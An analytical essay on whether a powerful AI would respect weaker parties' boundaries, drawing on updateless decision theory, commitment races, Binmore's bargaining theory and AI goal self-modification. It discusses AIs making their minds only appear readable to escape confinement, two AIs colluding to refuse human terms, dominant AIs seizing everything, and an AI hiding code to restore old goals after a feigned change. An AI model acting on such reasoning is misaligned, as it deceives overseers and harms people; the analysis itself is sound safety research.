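An AI deciding whether to respect people's boundaries has to consider whether they would have kept it locked up if it had been planning to betray them. People may well be more likely to release an AI that shares their values than one that doesn't, but this doesn't help much, because this AI may be able to see that they were looking for signs of betrayal in the wrong place. Soares agrees that the AI has an incentive to make its mind readable to them, but thinks it has a stronger incentive to make its mind only look readable.

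Competition between laboratories weakens the humans' bargaining position. Suppose they demand half the universe from an AI that wants paperclips, and this AI knows that the next laboratory's AI wants staples. One commenter on the essay imagines the two AIs making a deal without communicating. The first refuses the humans' terms and stays locked up. The second, once released, turns three quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs do better than they would have if the humans had got their half.

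Soares's argument is convincing, but it applies only to people who can't read the AI they release. Soares accepts that two AIs with the right decision theory would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would get more of what it wants. People who learned to read an AI's future choices would also have something to bargain with. Soares replies that anyone who could do that could probably build an AI that helped them without a bargain.

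### Whether a tiny share is different

Another commenter accepts Soares's conclusion about large shares of the universe but not about tiny ones. The commenter thinks an AI with alien goals is still somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of people now alive. A trillionth of the reachable universe would be vast by human standards.

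This reply is about *C* in the inequality rather than *q*. Suppose the strong party would hold 10,000 units if it took everything, and respecting the weak party means giving up only 20 of them. With square-root utility, respect lowers the strong party's utility by only 0.10, while keeping 20 units would be worth 4.47 to it if it were weak. At even odds, *q* now has to exceed only about 0.02. But with linear utility, the loss and the gain are both 20 no matter how much else there is, so the AI still needs the other party's conduct to depend fully on its policy. Soares similarly points out that one star is a tiny part of the universe, but an AI could turn it into a great many paperclips.

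Soares also thinks that *q* could be smaller than people expect, because a superintelligence could plausibly rule out even a tiny chance that the humans' decision depended on the AI's plans by studying how they made it. A single star system is roughly a 10<sup>−24</sup> share of the reachable universe, so a very small chance could be enough to make giving the humans one worthwhile. But Soares says that ruling out a chance that small takes fewer than 80 coin tosses' worth of evidence.

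Someone else might compensate the AI instead. A commenter suggests that humans who succeed in building a friendly AI, in other branches of a quantum multiverse, could give some of their resources to the paperclip-maker's goals in return for its sparing people here. Soares first objects that those humans could spend the resources on lives they value in their own branches. They would also have to guess which of many possible goals the AI had. But Soares concedes that they might buy an asteroid for humans in many places if such trades took few resources to make and their own returns on extra resources diminished fast enough. Another commenter claims to have roughly this kind of preference, and would rather be certain of a utopia for 100 million people, including loved ones, than take a 1% chance of anything larger.

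A tiny share is therefore much easier to defend than half the universe, at least if someone involved has diminishing returns. But it may still protect its recipients poorly. The commenter who defends tiny shares thinks that an AI willing to grant one could easily kill hundreds of millions of people, in a conflict with humanity or while racing against other AIs, before handing over that share.

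## The objection that a dominant AI learns its position early

Suppose stronger parties spare an AI only if it respects boundaries itself. This arrangement is useful to the AI only if it might turn out to be weak. An AI that already knows it is the strongest party within reach can agree that respect is the best policy for an AI equally likely to be strong or weak, and still take the 20 units because it knows it is not in that position.

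The objection is hardest to answer for the most capable AIs. An AI has to be quite sophisticated to compare policies, work out how others will predict it, and bind itself to a rule. The same abilities help it estimate who would win a fight. If these abilities all develop together, there may never be a time when the AI understands why it should commit but doesn't yet know whether it is strong.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't remove this difficulty, because the prior the AI uses to evaluate its policies may already include the information that it is dominant.

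### What an agent knew before it committed

An agent that becomes updateless at a given moment ignores only what it learns afterwards, and whatever it already knew stays in its prior. Suppose God's coin lands heads on Monday, you see it, and on Tuesday you resolve to follow UDT from then on. If your prior is whatever you believed on Tuesday, it gives heads a probability of 1, so you refuse to hand over the $5. You will pay only for coins whose results you learn after Tuesday.

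Causal decision theory (CDT) produces a similar cut-off. Suppose an AI that uses CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem, where the closed box is full only if a predictor expected the AI to leave the second box. The AI can rewrite itself on Monday. If the predictor will examine it on Tuesday, the new code will affect the prediction, so the AI chooses a successor that leaves the second box. If the predictor examined it on Sunday, the closed box is already full or empty, so the AI chooses a successor that takes both. The resulting successor, which decision theorists call "son of CDT", treats predictors differently depending on when they made their predictions.

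A mining AI that used CDT would behave the same way. If it rewrote itself before learning which network was stronger, and expected stronger parties to read its new code, it might well build a successor that spared weaker ones. But if it already knew the other network was helpless, it would build a successor that took everything.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* tentatively favours a "son of EDT", the successor that evidential decision theory would choose. This agent would choose its commitments using everything it knew at the time. That is sensible for most purposes, but an AI that knew it was dominant would base its commitments partly on that knowledge.

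### How much evidence of strength is too much

The case for respect can fail even if the AI is uncertain of its strength. With full policy dependence, the inequality from the previous section implies that respect does better than taking everything in the square-root game only while the AI's chance of being strong is below about 0.81. At 0.8, the AI expects 8.05 from respect and 8.00 from taking everything. At 0.99, it expects 8.90 and 9.90, so an AI that became updateless at that point would commit to taking everything.

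The limit falls to about 0.68 if respecting boundaries raises the AI's chance of being spared by only 50 percentage points. An AI with linear utility prefers to take once its chance of being strong exceeds one half, so the slightest evidence of an advantage is enough to make it prefer taking.

Respect survives stronger evidence of dominance when the strong party gives up very little by it. If the weak party has 20 units out of 10,000, the limit for a square-root AI rises to about 0.98. Raising the limit to 0.99 takes a total of about 49,000 units, with the weak party still holding 20. An AI that was nearly sure of its dominance might therefore still commit to respecting a small holding, but not a fifth of the total.

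### Why early information destroys insurance

Economists know this problem from insurance markets. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) describes a market in which people trade claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two states of the world. Someone whose claims pay mostly in one state can trade some of them for claims that pay in the other, to have corn either way. If an outsider announces the state before trading opens, half the claims become worthless and their owners can no longer trade them. Nobody knows beforehand whom the announcement will favour, so risk-averse people would pay the outsider not to make it. This loss of insurance is now called the Hirshleifer effect.

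In the 100-unit game, announcing the roles before the parties adopt a policy has the same effect. The strong party takes everything. For an AI whose utility is the square root of the units it receives, and which is equally likely to be the strong or the weak party, expected utility falls from 6.71 to 5.00.

An accurate enough forecast of which party will be strong does as much damage as certainty. Suppose a forecast names the likely strong party before either has chosen a policy. If it is right 70% of the time, both still prefer respect and the average does not fall. If it is right 90% of the time, the favoured party prefers to take, the other has no reason to spare it, and the average falls to 5.00.

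Hirshleifer finds no such loss if people have traded to the positions they want before the announcement. Likewise, an AI that learns it is strong doesn't lose its insurance if its policy is already in place and it can't back out.

Private knowledge is also a problem because the person who has it can gain at others' expense. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, being the only one to learn the state raises a person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, but if everybody is told, it stays at 9.54. Similarly, an AI that secretly knew it was strong would gain by staying out of an agreement to respect boundaries, while one that knew it was weak would be eager to join. Willingness to join would then be a sign of weakness, which might deter even AIs that were unsure of their strength.

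Early information can also be useful. Hirshleifer points out that it helps people invest in the right things, and *The Two Faces of Information* notes that it helps them insure themselves, though it weakens market insurance. A weak network that learned its position early could hide its stores or build walls. The 100-unit game doesn't allow this, so it probably makes early information look somewhat worse than it would be in practice.

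### The deals that remain at long odds

Boundary respect is only one possible arrangement, and a party with poor odds could settle for less. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers two great powers, each of which might gain a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, which leaves 9,800 units to bargain over.

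The same calculation works for the 100-unit game if the strong party takes everything when there is no deal. A square-root AI with a chance *p* of being strong would accept as little as a guaranteed 100*p*² units, and the other party would accept as little as 100(1 − *p*)², which leaves the rest of the 100 units as surplus.

| Chance that one side wins | Surplus in the 100-unit game | Surplus in Forethought's example |
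|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 9% |

Some deal is therefore possible until one side is certain to win. But in the 100-unit game, a side with a 99% chance of winning demands at least 98 units. That leaves the other at most about 2, a tenth of what its boundary would have protected if it had turned out weak. Both sides accept an even split only while each has between about a 29% and 71% chance of winning. In Forethought's example, where returns diminish faster, the range is 8% to 92%.

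Forethought also shows that waiting shrinks the surplus on average, whatever the odds are now. Suppose one party in the 100-unit game has a 0.8 chance of being strong, which leaves a surplus of 32 units. News tomorrow is equally likely to move that chance to 0.7 or 0.9. The surplus would then be 42 or 18, an average of 30. The weaker side has more reason to hurry, but it can offer the stronger side a larger share of today's surplus to agree now.

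### How far back the prior should go

A defender of UDT could reply that the AI should use an older prior, from before it learned of its strength. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it is obvious that an agent should commit to something like UDT from now on if it can, and he has no doubts about judging decisions from roughly his 2012 beliefs. But he asks whether to go back another year, to when these arguments were new, or to an idealised version of one's first coherent beliefs. An agent could go back even further, to a point where it barely knew its own values or didn't know basic arithmetic.

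Whether the AI should respect boundaries can depend on which stage of its learning its prior comes from. Suppose it first gave itself a 0.5 chance of being strong, then 0.7 after learning which company had built it, and 0.95 after learning how much computing power it had. With square-root utility and full policy dependence, it should respect boundaries if its prior comes from either of the first two stages and take everything if it comes from the third, even though its current evidence and goals are the same in each case.

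*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back an agent should go when choosing its commitments. The strongest version goes back to before the agent existed, in case someone examined its design when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then have to choose knowing only what pure reason could tell it about the universe. The essay rejects this design ("I just would not build a robot that way") because it magnifies any error in the prior. An ordinary learner can discover and correct foolish initial beliefs, but a completely updateless agent could follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

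An agent that goes back to too early a state of knowledge may also no longer know what it wants, and then it can't compare policies. If the AI keeps its present goals but forgets everything else, it reasons from a combination of goals and knowledge that it never had.

The most natural starting point may be when the agent first knows the basic facts about its world, but this doesn't settle which facts are basic. In the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, one participant doubts that priors are merely subjective and thinks philosophers still have to work out what they should be. If they succeed, there could be a non-arbitrary choice of prior. Even so, a selfish AI that knew it was dominant would need a reason to adopt that prior, and it would currently judge the best prior to be the one that lets it take the 20 units.

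Another proposal is for an agent to use all the mathematics and logic it can work out, but to follow a policy that still gives weight to cases its observations have ruled out. This keeps the agent from being permanently wrong about arithmetic. But an AI might discover its strength by calculation. If it used facts it already had to work out how to build a much better weapon, it would be free to act on the advantage.

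### Whether a trained AI is ever ignorant of its power

A language model begins training with random weights. At that point it knows nothing about its own power, but it also has no beliefs or goals with which to choose a policy. Training on human writing gives it concepts such as "policy" and "boundary", along with histories of conquest, accounts of the computer industry and predictions about AI. Such a model probably couldn't understand the argument for committing without also knowing that AIs might become very powerful.

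An AI that knows this much still doesn't know whether it is dominant. The text it learns from mostly predates it, so it has to estimate its abilities from descriptions of earlier models. It also can't know in advance what machines its owners will connect it to, or what rival companies will have built by then. Suppose it gives itself a 30% chance of ever being able to overpower the people around it. That is well below the threshold of 0.81, so a square-root AI would still have reason to respect people's boundaries if they could make their treatment of it depend on its policy.

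However, the AI is more uncertain about its strength relative to some parties than to others. It may know that it is software built by a large company but have little idea how it ranks among other such systems. Its chance of being stronger than another AI might be close to one half, while its chance of being stronger than a small town is much higher. It would then have a better reason to commit to respecting other AIs' boundaries, as protection in case they are stronger, than to commit to respecting the town's.

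This ignorance may also become rarer with each generation of AIs. If some AIs came to control much of the economy, the training data for later models would describe it. Forethought makes a similar point about people and states, who face only a partial veil of ignorance. It says the run-up to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, is plausibly the last time they will share deep ignorance about such lasting outcomes.

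### Choosing the starting point for the AI

Developers could choose the AI's starting point by designing it to judge its policies towards others as if it had an even chance of being weak, whatever it later learned. The AI could still know its strength. A mining AI could use precise information about the other network's size to avoid collisions and plan its own digging, as long as this didn't affect whether it took the other's fuel. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the more general point that an updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted.

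It is hard to decide which information the AI should set aside, because almost everything it learns about engineering or its rivals is also evidence about its power. Developers could limit the rule to a few decisions, such as whether to seize property or override someone's control of a machine. This looks more practical than freezing all the AI's beliefs at an early date, and less likely to preserve old mistakes.

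But an AI with an artificial prior no longer respects boundaries out of self-interest in the ordinary sense. If its real chance of being strong is 0.99, the rule lowers its expected utility from 9.90 to 8.90. Developers who can set the AI's prior could presumably train it to respect boundaries directly, or to care about the people they protect. The veil might still help developers decide what the rule should say and explain to the AI why it is reasonable.

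Another reply is that developers can train an AI to follow the policy before it has the abilities that would make it dominant. The AI could then have an interest in accepting the policy, because people would still be stronger and could refuse to expand its powers. Present systems are in roughly this position, since they run on hardware that people own and can switch off. This is the best answer to the objection, at least for now, but it relies on the policy lasting as the AI becomes stronger and on people being able to tell whether the AI has really adopted it.

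### Racing to commit

If the opportunity to commit closes as AIs learn their strength, they have a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that this reason applies just as well to aggressive commitments. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, so whoever commits first can control what the others do. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

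To see what this could mean for boundaries, suppose we change the 80/20 game so that the strong party can demand 15 of the weak party's 20 units and attack if the weak party refuses, and the weak party can destroy its own stores.

| Who commits first | What happens | Final units (strong, weak) |
|---|---|---|
| The weak party, to destroying its stores if attacked | The strong party gains nothing by attacking, so it drops the demand | 80, 20 |
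| The strong party, to attacking unless it gets 15 units | The weak party pays | 95, 5 |
| Both, without knowing of the other's commitment | The strong party attacks and the weak party destroys its stores | 80, 0 |

The strong party ends up with at least 80 units in every case, so it risks nothing by making the threat. The weak party can lose everything by resisting. A race to commit therefore seems likely to favour the side that was already ahead.

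On Kokotajlo's account, which agent commits first depends on what each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, rather than on clock time. An agent can even be influenced by another that it has only imagined, if it has imagined it in enough detail to predict it. An AI might therefore avoid thinking carefully about its rivals, for fear of discovering that it ought to give in. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it early, when they know least.

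Even agents that only want to stop bullying could end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One measures fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their resolutions require them to fight. Commitments to defend boundaries could cause the same problem. For example, two mining networks might sincerely vow to punish trespassers, then discover that both had counted the same seam of ore as their own.

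Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents could run into this problem even if they saw it coming. All of them would do better to think for longer, but each can gain by committing a little before the others. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but an AI could bind itself much more firmly by altering its code, and might have less to fear from retaliation. Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify much more thought, though he doesn't claim that disaster is likely. Aggressive commitments are also dangerous to whoever makes them, since they work only if enough of the others give way.

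A plain promise to leave weaker parties alone threatens nobody, so it is one of the safer commitments to make early. Promises to punish are more dangerous, especially where boundaries are unclear.

### No agreed line between learning and committing

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, argued in 2024 that updatelessness won't resolve such conflicts by itself. Suppose the mugging depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, instead of on a coin flip. An agent that works out the digit and acts on it may be better at mathematics, but it gives up the benefits of a policy that covers both possibilities. An agent faces the same choice with every piece of information. If it lets the information affect what it does, it can respond better to the world, but others may be able to exploit the way it responds.

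Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on what it had learned. No rule for deciding which information to use works regardless of the agent's beliefs. An agent will commit aggressively if it expects others to be timid, but remain flexible if it expects them to be aggressive. Two updateless agents with different priors can therefore choose conflicting policies, even if both are extremely intelligent.

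Yudkowsky and others expect superintelligent agents to coordinate well. Soto thinks greater intelligence may not help enough, because the opponents become more intelligent too. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Better reasoning helps agents find reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more than their share.

Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will agree on how updateless to be, or step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance. If so, the proposal can't assume that a stronger party will use the same starting point as the AI. A stronger party whose prior dates from after it learned of its strength will not honour a bargain that the AI believes they both made in ignorance.

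### Correcting a commitment without abandoning it

One possible repair lets an agent correct a prior that left out a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish being unsure which possibility is real from never having thought of a possibility. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan when it thinks of a new possibility. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given that possibility at "time 0", when it became updateless, and then follows the policy that would have been best under the revised prior.

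The example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver can predict Alice perfectly. Alice gets 0 if the other driver swerves, −1 if she alone swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans never to swerve, because she expects the other driver to predict this and swerve. Then the other driver keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict. If she decides that she should have given such drivers a probability of more than one in ten, her original plan was a mistake, so she swerves. A closed-minded Alice would keep to her plan and crash.

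However, a sane driver who knows that Alice is open-minded can exploit this by driving straight at her, so that she thinks of drivers who never swerve and swerves herself. Macé and colleagues also define a version that returns to the old plan whenever changing it would let someone exploit the agent like this. But this version sometimes requires Alice to follow a plan that she now thinks was wrong from the start. They prefer the first version and accept that others can sometimes exploit it.

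Forethought suggests something similar for early deals between people. The parties could agree that a future AI model may cancel their deal if it judges that the deal was poorly conceived given what they could have known, but not just because it turned out badly for one of them.

The same distinction limits a dominant AI's excuses. If it considered at time 0 that it might be strong, finding out that it is strong gives it no reason to revise its prior. But open-mindedness can also hurt the weak. Suppose a square-root AI, having thought only about other AIs, gave itself even odds of being the stronger party and committed to respect. It then realises that it will also meet many settlements that could never threaten anyone, and decides it should have expected them to make up 70% of its encounters. Its revised chance of being the stronger party is 0.85. If it must apply one rule to everyone, it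 will now take everything, and if it can apply two, it will spare the other AIs and rob the settlements.

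## What keeps the policy in force once the AI is dominant

Suppose an AI with square-root utility committed to respecting boundaries before it knew how strong it was, and has since become dominant. Taking the weak party's 20 units would raise its utility from 8.94 to 10, a modest gain of 1.06 that nothing in the game offsets.

Harsanyi and Rawls face the same difficulty, since the people in their theories already know who they are when they have to act. Harsanyi relies on "moral commitment" to hold them to what they would have agreed to behind the veil, and Rawls relies on a "natural duty" to comply with just institutions. The economist Ken Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, objects that both invented an enforcer. Binmore himself works out what people would agree to with a real enforcer and without one.

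### Tossing the coin again

*Naturalizing Harsanyi and Rawls* (Binmore, 2008) considers a society of two people, Adam and Eve, who bargain as if a coin toss would decide who will be Adam and who will be Eve. *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy* (Ślepowroński) illustrates the theory with a game from one of Binmore's books. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places, three of which matter here. They value the places differently, and if they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2.

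| Place | Payoffs (Adam, Eve) | Gains over not meeting (Adam, Eve) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28, 26 | 24, 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 34, 22 | 30, 20 | 25 |
| 8 | 40, 18 | 36, 16 | 26 |

Suppose both accept that a unit of Adam's utility is worth the same as a unit of Eve's. (Binmore's argument allows other exchange rates, as long as both use the same one.) Suppose also that an all-powerful ruler with no interests of his own will enforce whatever they agree to. Neither knows which role is theirs, so neither has a reason to favour Adam or Eve, and both want the place with the highest average gain. They therefore reach Harsanyi's utilitarian result and choose place 8, which has the highest total payoff of the ten.

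Without a ruler to enforce the first coin toss, you have no reason to accept it if you turn out to be Eve. You will gain 16 at place 8, but another toss would give you an even chance of gaining 36, so you call for one. Whoever loses the second toss will call for a third. Only agreements that give Adam and Eve equal gains survive, because then nobody can do better by tossing again. The best of these is place 6, where both gain 24.

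In general, the agreement without an enforcer is the one that maximises

$$\min\{\,U(x_A-\xi_A),\; V(x_E-\xi_E)\,\}$$

Here *x* stands for what Adam and Eve get under the agreement, *ξ* for what they get without one, and *U* and *V* convert their utilities to a common scale. The formula favours whoever gains less, much as Rawls's difference principle favours the worst-off. Adam and Eve maximise expected utility throughout, rather than using maximin to make decisions. Their agreement is egalitarian because they can't hold each other to any other kind. On average, each gets 2 units less than they would with an enforcer.

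### Strains of commitment

Binmore thinks Rawls came close to this argument in discussing the "strains of commitment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the parties in Rawls's original position commit themselves to principles as well as agreeing on them. Rawls concludes that they must ask whether they could keep the agreement in any position they might turn out to hold, and must avoid one they could keep only with great difficulty. He uses this against utilitarianism, which might require the worst-off to accept poorer lives so that others can have more. Binmore takes the idea to its logical extreme and counts an agreement only if everybody still has a reason to keep it.

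In the 100-unit game, a dominant AI with square-root utility loses 1.06 units of utility if it respects the weak party's boundary instead of taking everything, and 2.93 if it shares equally. An AI that doubts it would keep its commitment therefore has a reason to prefer boundaries, even though equal shares have higher expected utility behind the veil. Suppose whichever party became strong would certainly keep a rule of boundary respect, but might abandon a rule of equal shares and take everything. Boundary respect is then the better rule if the chance of abandoning equal shares is more than about 18%.

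That calculation assumes the AI would find a small sacrifice easier to make than a large one. People often do, partly because habit and a sense of justice help them resist small temptations. An AI that simply picks the highest-utility option would give in to a temptation of 1.06 as readily as to one of 2.93.

### A party that can refuse to bargain

Binmore's egalitarian result depends on the loser being able to reopen the bargain. Eve can do this because Adam gets only 4 if she stays away. The weak party in the 100-unit game can ask for another toss, but the strong party doesn't need to agree. There is also no real coin to toss again, since the AI's strength lies in its machines and skills.

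Under the same formula, the weak party gets nothing. The formula measures each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement, which here is 100 units for the strong party and none for the weak party. No division of 100 units gives the strong party more than it already gets, so it has nothing to gain by bargaining.

Binmore usually argues that repeated dealings can take the place of an enforcer. According to the folk theorem, people who deal with each other indefinitely can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. Diamond dealers in Antwerp, for example, hand stones to one another for inspection without written contracts, because they exclude anyone they suspect of cheating. But exclusion doesn't deter a party that doesn't need the market. The strong party can still get 100 units whatever the weak party does, so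 repetition doesn't protect the weak party.

The strong party would offer the weak party something if the weak party were useful. Suppose the 100 units arrive anew each year, and the two parties can produce another 40 by working together. The strong party then does better by cooperating as long as it gets more than 100 of the 140 units. If utility is linear and they split the gain evenly, the strong party gets 120 and the weak party gets 20, which is what its boundary would have protected. This arrangement doesn't require a veil of ignorance, a promise or a court, but it lasts only until the strong party builds a machine that can do the weak party's work.

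Power also affects what people consider fair. In Binmore's account, people learn from their culture how to weigh Adam's gains against Eve's, and these weights gradually change until a fair agreement gives both what they would have got by hard bargaining. In the meeting game, that agreement is place 7. Binmore concludes that "appeals to fairness that ignore the realities of power are doomed". Ślepowroński points out that the theory does not even out differences in force or intelligence, so its egalitarianism can permit very unequal results. If this is right, an AI that learned its idea of fairness from people who could switch it off might not keep that idea for long once they no longer could.

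People could try to supply the missing ruler, perhaps by building another AI to police the first. But Binmore notes that even government officials have their own interests. An AI strong enough to restrain every other AI would be the dominant party, and something would have to restrain it.

### Binding by character

If nothing outside the AI can hold it to its policy, it has to restrain itself. In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) warns that "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment", because a real one needs some means of enforcement. Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* that an agent's own character can enforce its commitments. He contrasts a *straightforward maximiser*, which does whatever benefits it most at each moment, with a *constrained maximiser*, which keeps its agreements with those it expects to keep theirs, even when it could gain by cheating.

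Constrained maximisers do better than cheats only if others can tell them apart. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose two people get ⅔ each if both keep an agreement and ⅓ each if neither does, while someone who cheats an honest partner gets 1 and leaves the partner with 0. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better only if the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet is more than three times the chance that one of them is exploited when meeting a cheat. If only a tenth are, it has to be more than eleven times that chance.

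In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) doubts that people have dispositions of this kind that others can read. In laboratory experiments, nearly all subjects who play the prisoner's dilemma for money end up defecting after about ten rounds. An AI's dispositions might be easier to read, since it can let others inspect its code.

Constrained maximisation still offers little to a party that was always helpless. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with those who have something to offer, and Gauthier accepts that morality based on mutual benefit leaves out anyone who doesn't. His proviso against gaining by making others worse off also presupposes that the parties expect to cooperate. A constrained maximiser that became dominant could therefore rob the helpless party and still be acting on the same disposition. It would refrain from robbing only those it had made an agreement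 with when it still needed them.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defends a broader kind of steadfastness that he calls resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted the plan, even if it would choose differently when starting afresh. McClennen contrasts this with sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts its own later behaviour and plans around it. Ulysses, for example, told his crew to tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to tempt him.

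A sophisticated AI would need something to bind it to its policy. Suppose that it has even odds of being strong, that stronger parties will spare it only if it can't break its policy, and that it can buy a device to guarantee this. It would pay up to 16 units for the device, whether it turned out to be strong or weak. At that price, it ends up with 64 units if strong or 4 if weak, an average utility of 5, which is the same as it expects from a policy of taking everything. A resolute AI wouldn't need the device and could keep the 16 units, provided that others could see it was resolute.

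Sticking to a resolution is easy to defend when the agent will later be glad it did. Someone who keeps to a savings plan resists temptation now and has more money in old age. A dominant AI that keeps respecting others' boundaries will never be glad of it in this way, because the policy would have protected it only if it had turned out to be weak.

### Changing what the AI wants

An AI could change its goals so that it doesn't need resolve to keep to the policy. If it permanently subtracts 2 from its utility for seizing what lies inside another agent's boundary, seizure is worth 8 to it and respect is worth 8.94, so it prefers respect. Any penalty above 1.06 would be enough to protect these 20 units.

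Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain why an AI might change its own goals. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) They imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would probably foresee that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. This serves its original goal, because it could make no paperclips if it were switched off.

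Later the AI realises that everyone else still has reason to fear it, so it gives a third of the weight to humanity's flourishing. It also makes its code easier to read, because people know an AI might only pretend to care until it was safe from them. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would change its goals:

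1. The AI expects to do better by its old goals if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would fail the second condition and would probably not change its goals. This kind of binding therefore requires a period when the AI can rewrite itself but is still weak enough to need others' trust. It also requires people who can check what the AI has done.

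Even then, the AI would serve its old goals better by only appearing to change. It could genuinely change its goals but also hide a program that would restore the old ones later. The changed AI would not want them restored, so it would have to search its own code for a program its earlier self might have planted, perhaps along with false memories. Other agents would also worry about a hidden program, so the change would reassure them less and be less valuable to the AI.

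The ability to rewrite goals also makes reputation a weaker deterrent to cheating. An AI that broke its word could win back trust by visibly rewriting itself, so it would have less to lose. But an AI that could rewrite itself and chose not to would look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare it to someone entering a business negotiation who could cast a spell that would compel them to tell the truth, but doesn't.

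A sincere change of goals can also have results the AI never intended. In another of their examples, a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker form an alliance and each adopt a half-and-half mixture of the two goals. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Giving in is the better choice by the mixed goals, so the former paperclip-maker ends up working against paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing in advance any later change that would make things worse by its original goals.

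That safeguard would put anyone who relied on the AI's restraint at risk. If the AI's original goals were entirely selfish, it could drop its concern for boundaries whenever doing so served those goals. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that partners will trust an AI less if its earlier goals still influence which changes it may make.

### Restraint that survives redesign

A dominant AI will probably go on improving its software and building successors. A policy it would delete at the first opportunity gives little protection, however sincerely it was adopted. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent would not want to change itself. A property *tiles*, in their terms, if an agent that has it would not prefer to remove it from itself at later times, so that the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. They sketch tiling proofs for both of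 Wei Dai's versions of updateless decision theory.

The proof for UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, starts with any policy that involves the agent rewriting itself. Another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, because the agent can give the responses that the new code would have given. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is *fair*, by which they mean that an agent's expected utility depends only on how it behaves, not on what produces that behaviour. The two policies are then equally good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

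This is the most encouraging result so far for the boundary game. A UDT agent that finds out it is dominant has nothing to gain, judged from its prior, by deleting its restraint. But this depends on the fairness assumption, which fails if others reward an AI for having code that is easy to read, as in the paperclip story. Two AIs that behave identically could then get different outcomes.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this proof, because UDT 1.1 decides everything in one enormous calculation and never has to trust its later self. Real agents must work out what to do as they go, so a realistic result must allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self or successor will do, a requirement they call the Vingean principle.

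UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, because it chooses its response to each observation separately. But those responses may be poorly coordinated, as with the two copies that had to press different buttons. Such an agent could therefore have a good reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

A second theorem rules this problem out by assuming that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good one response at a time. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Their third theorem lets the agent reason about itself more realistically, but it needs five assumptions:

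- Each act of rewriting changes only one response, and can't set off further rewriting.
- Forcing a later response by rewriting is worth exactly as much as choosing that response anyway.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, even if it doesn't know what it will do.
- Its best response to one observation stays the best when it also takes its response to another into account.
- It expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best one it could specify now.

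The last assumption is like assuming you know how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The first assumption excludes most of what a dominant AI might do, such as designing an entirely new system. Demski and colleagues think they could relax it considerably, but expect some limit to remain, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea.

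Tiling also preserves bad policies as reliably as good ones, including any that come from a foolish prior. Demski and colleagues therefore want an updateless agent to use later information unless its prior gives it a good reason not to. Their example is a counterfactual mugging in which you first watch several practice tosses of a biased coin. You should use those tosses to estimate the odds if the predictor asks only what you would do after seeing them, but ignore them if it averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen.

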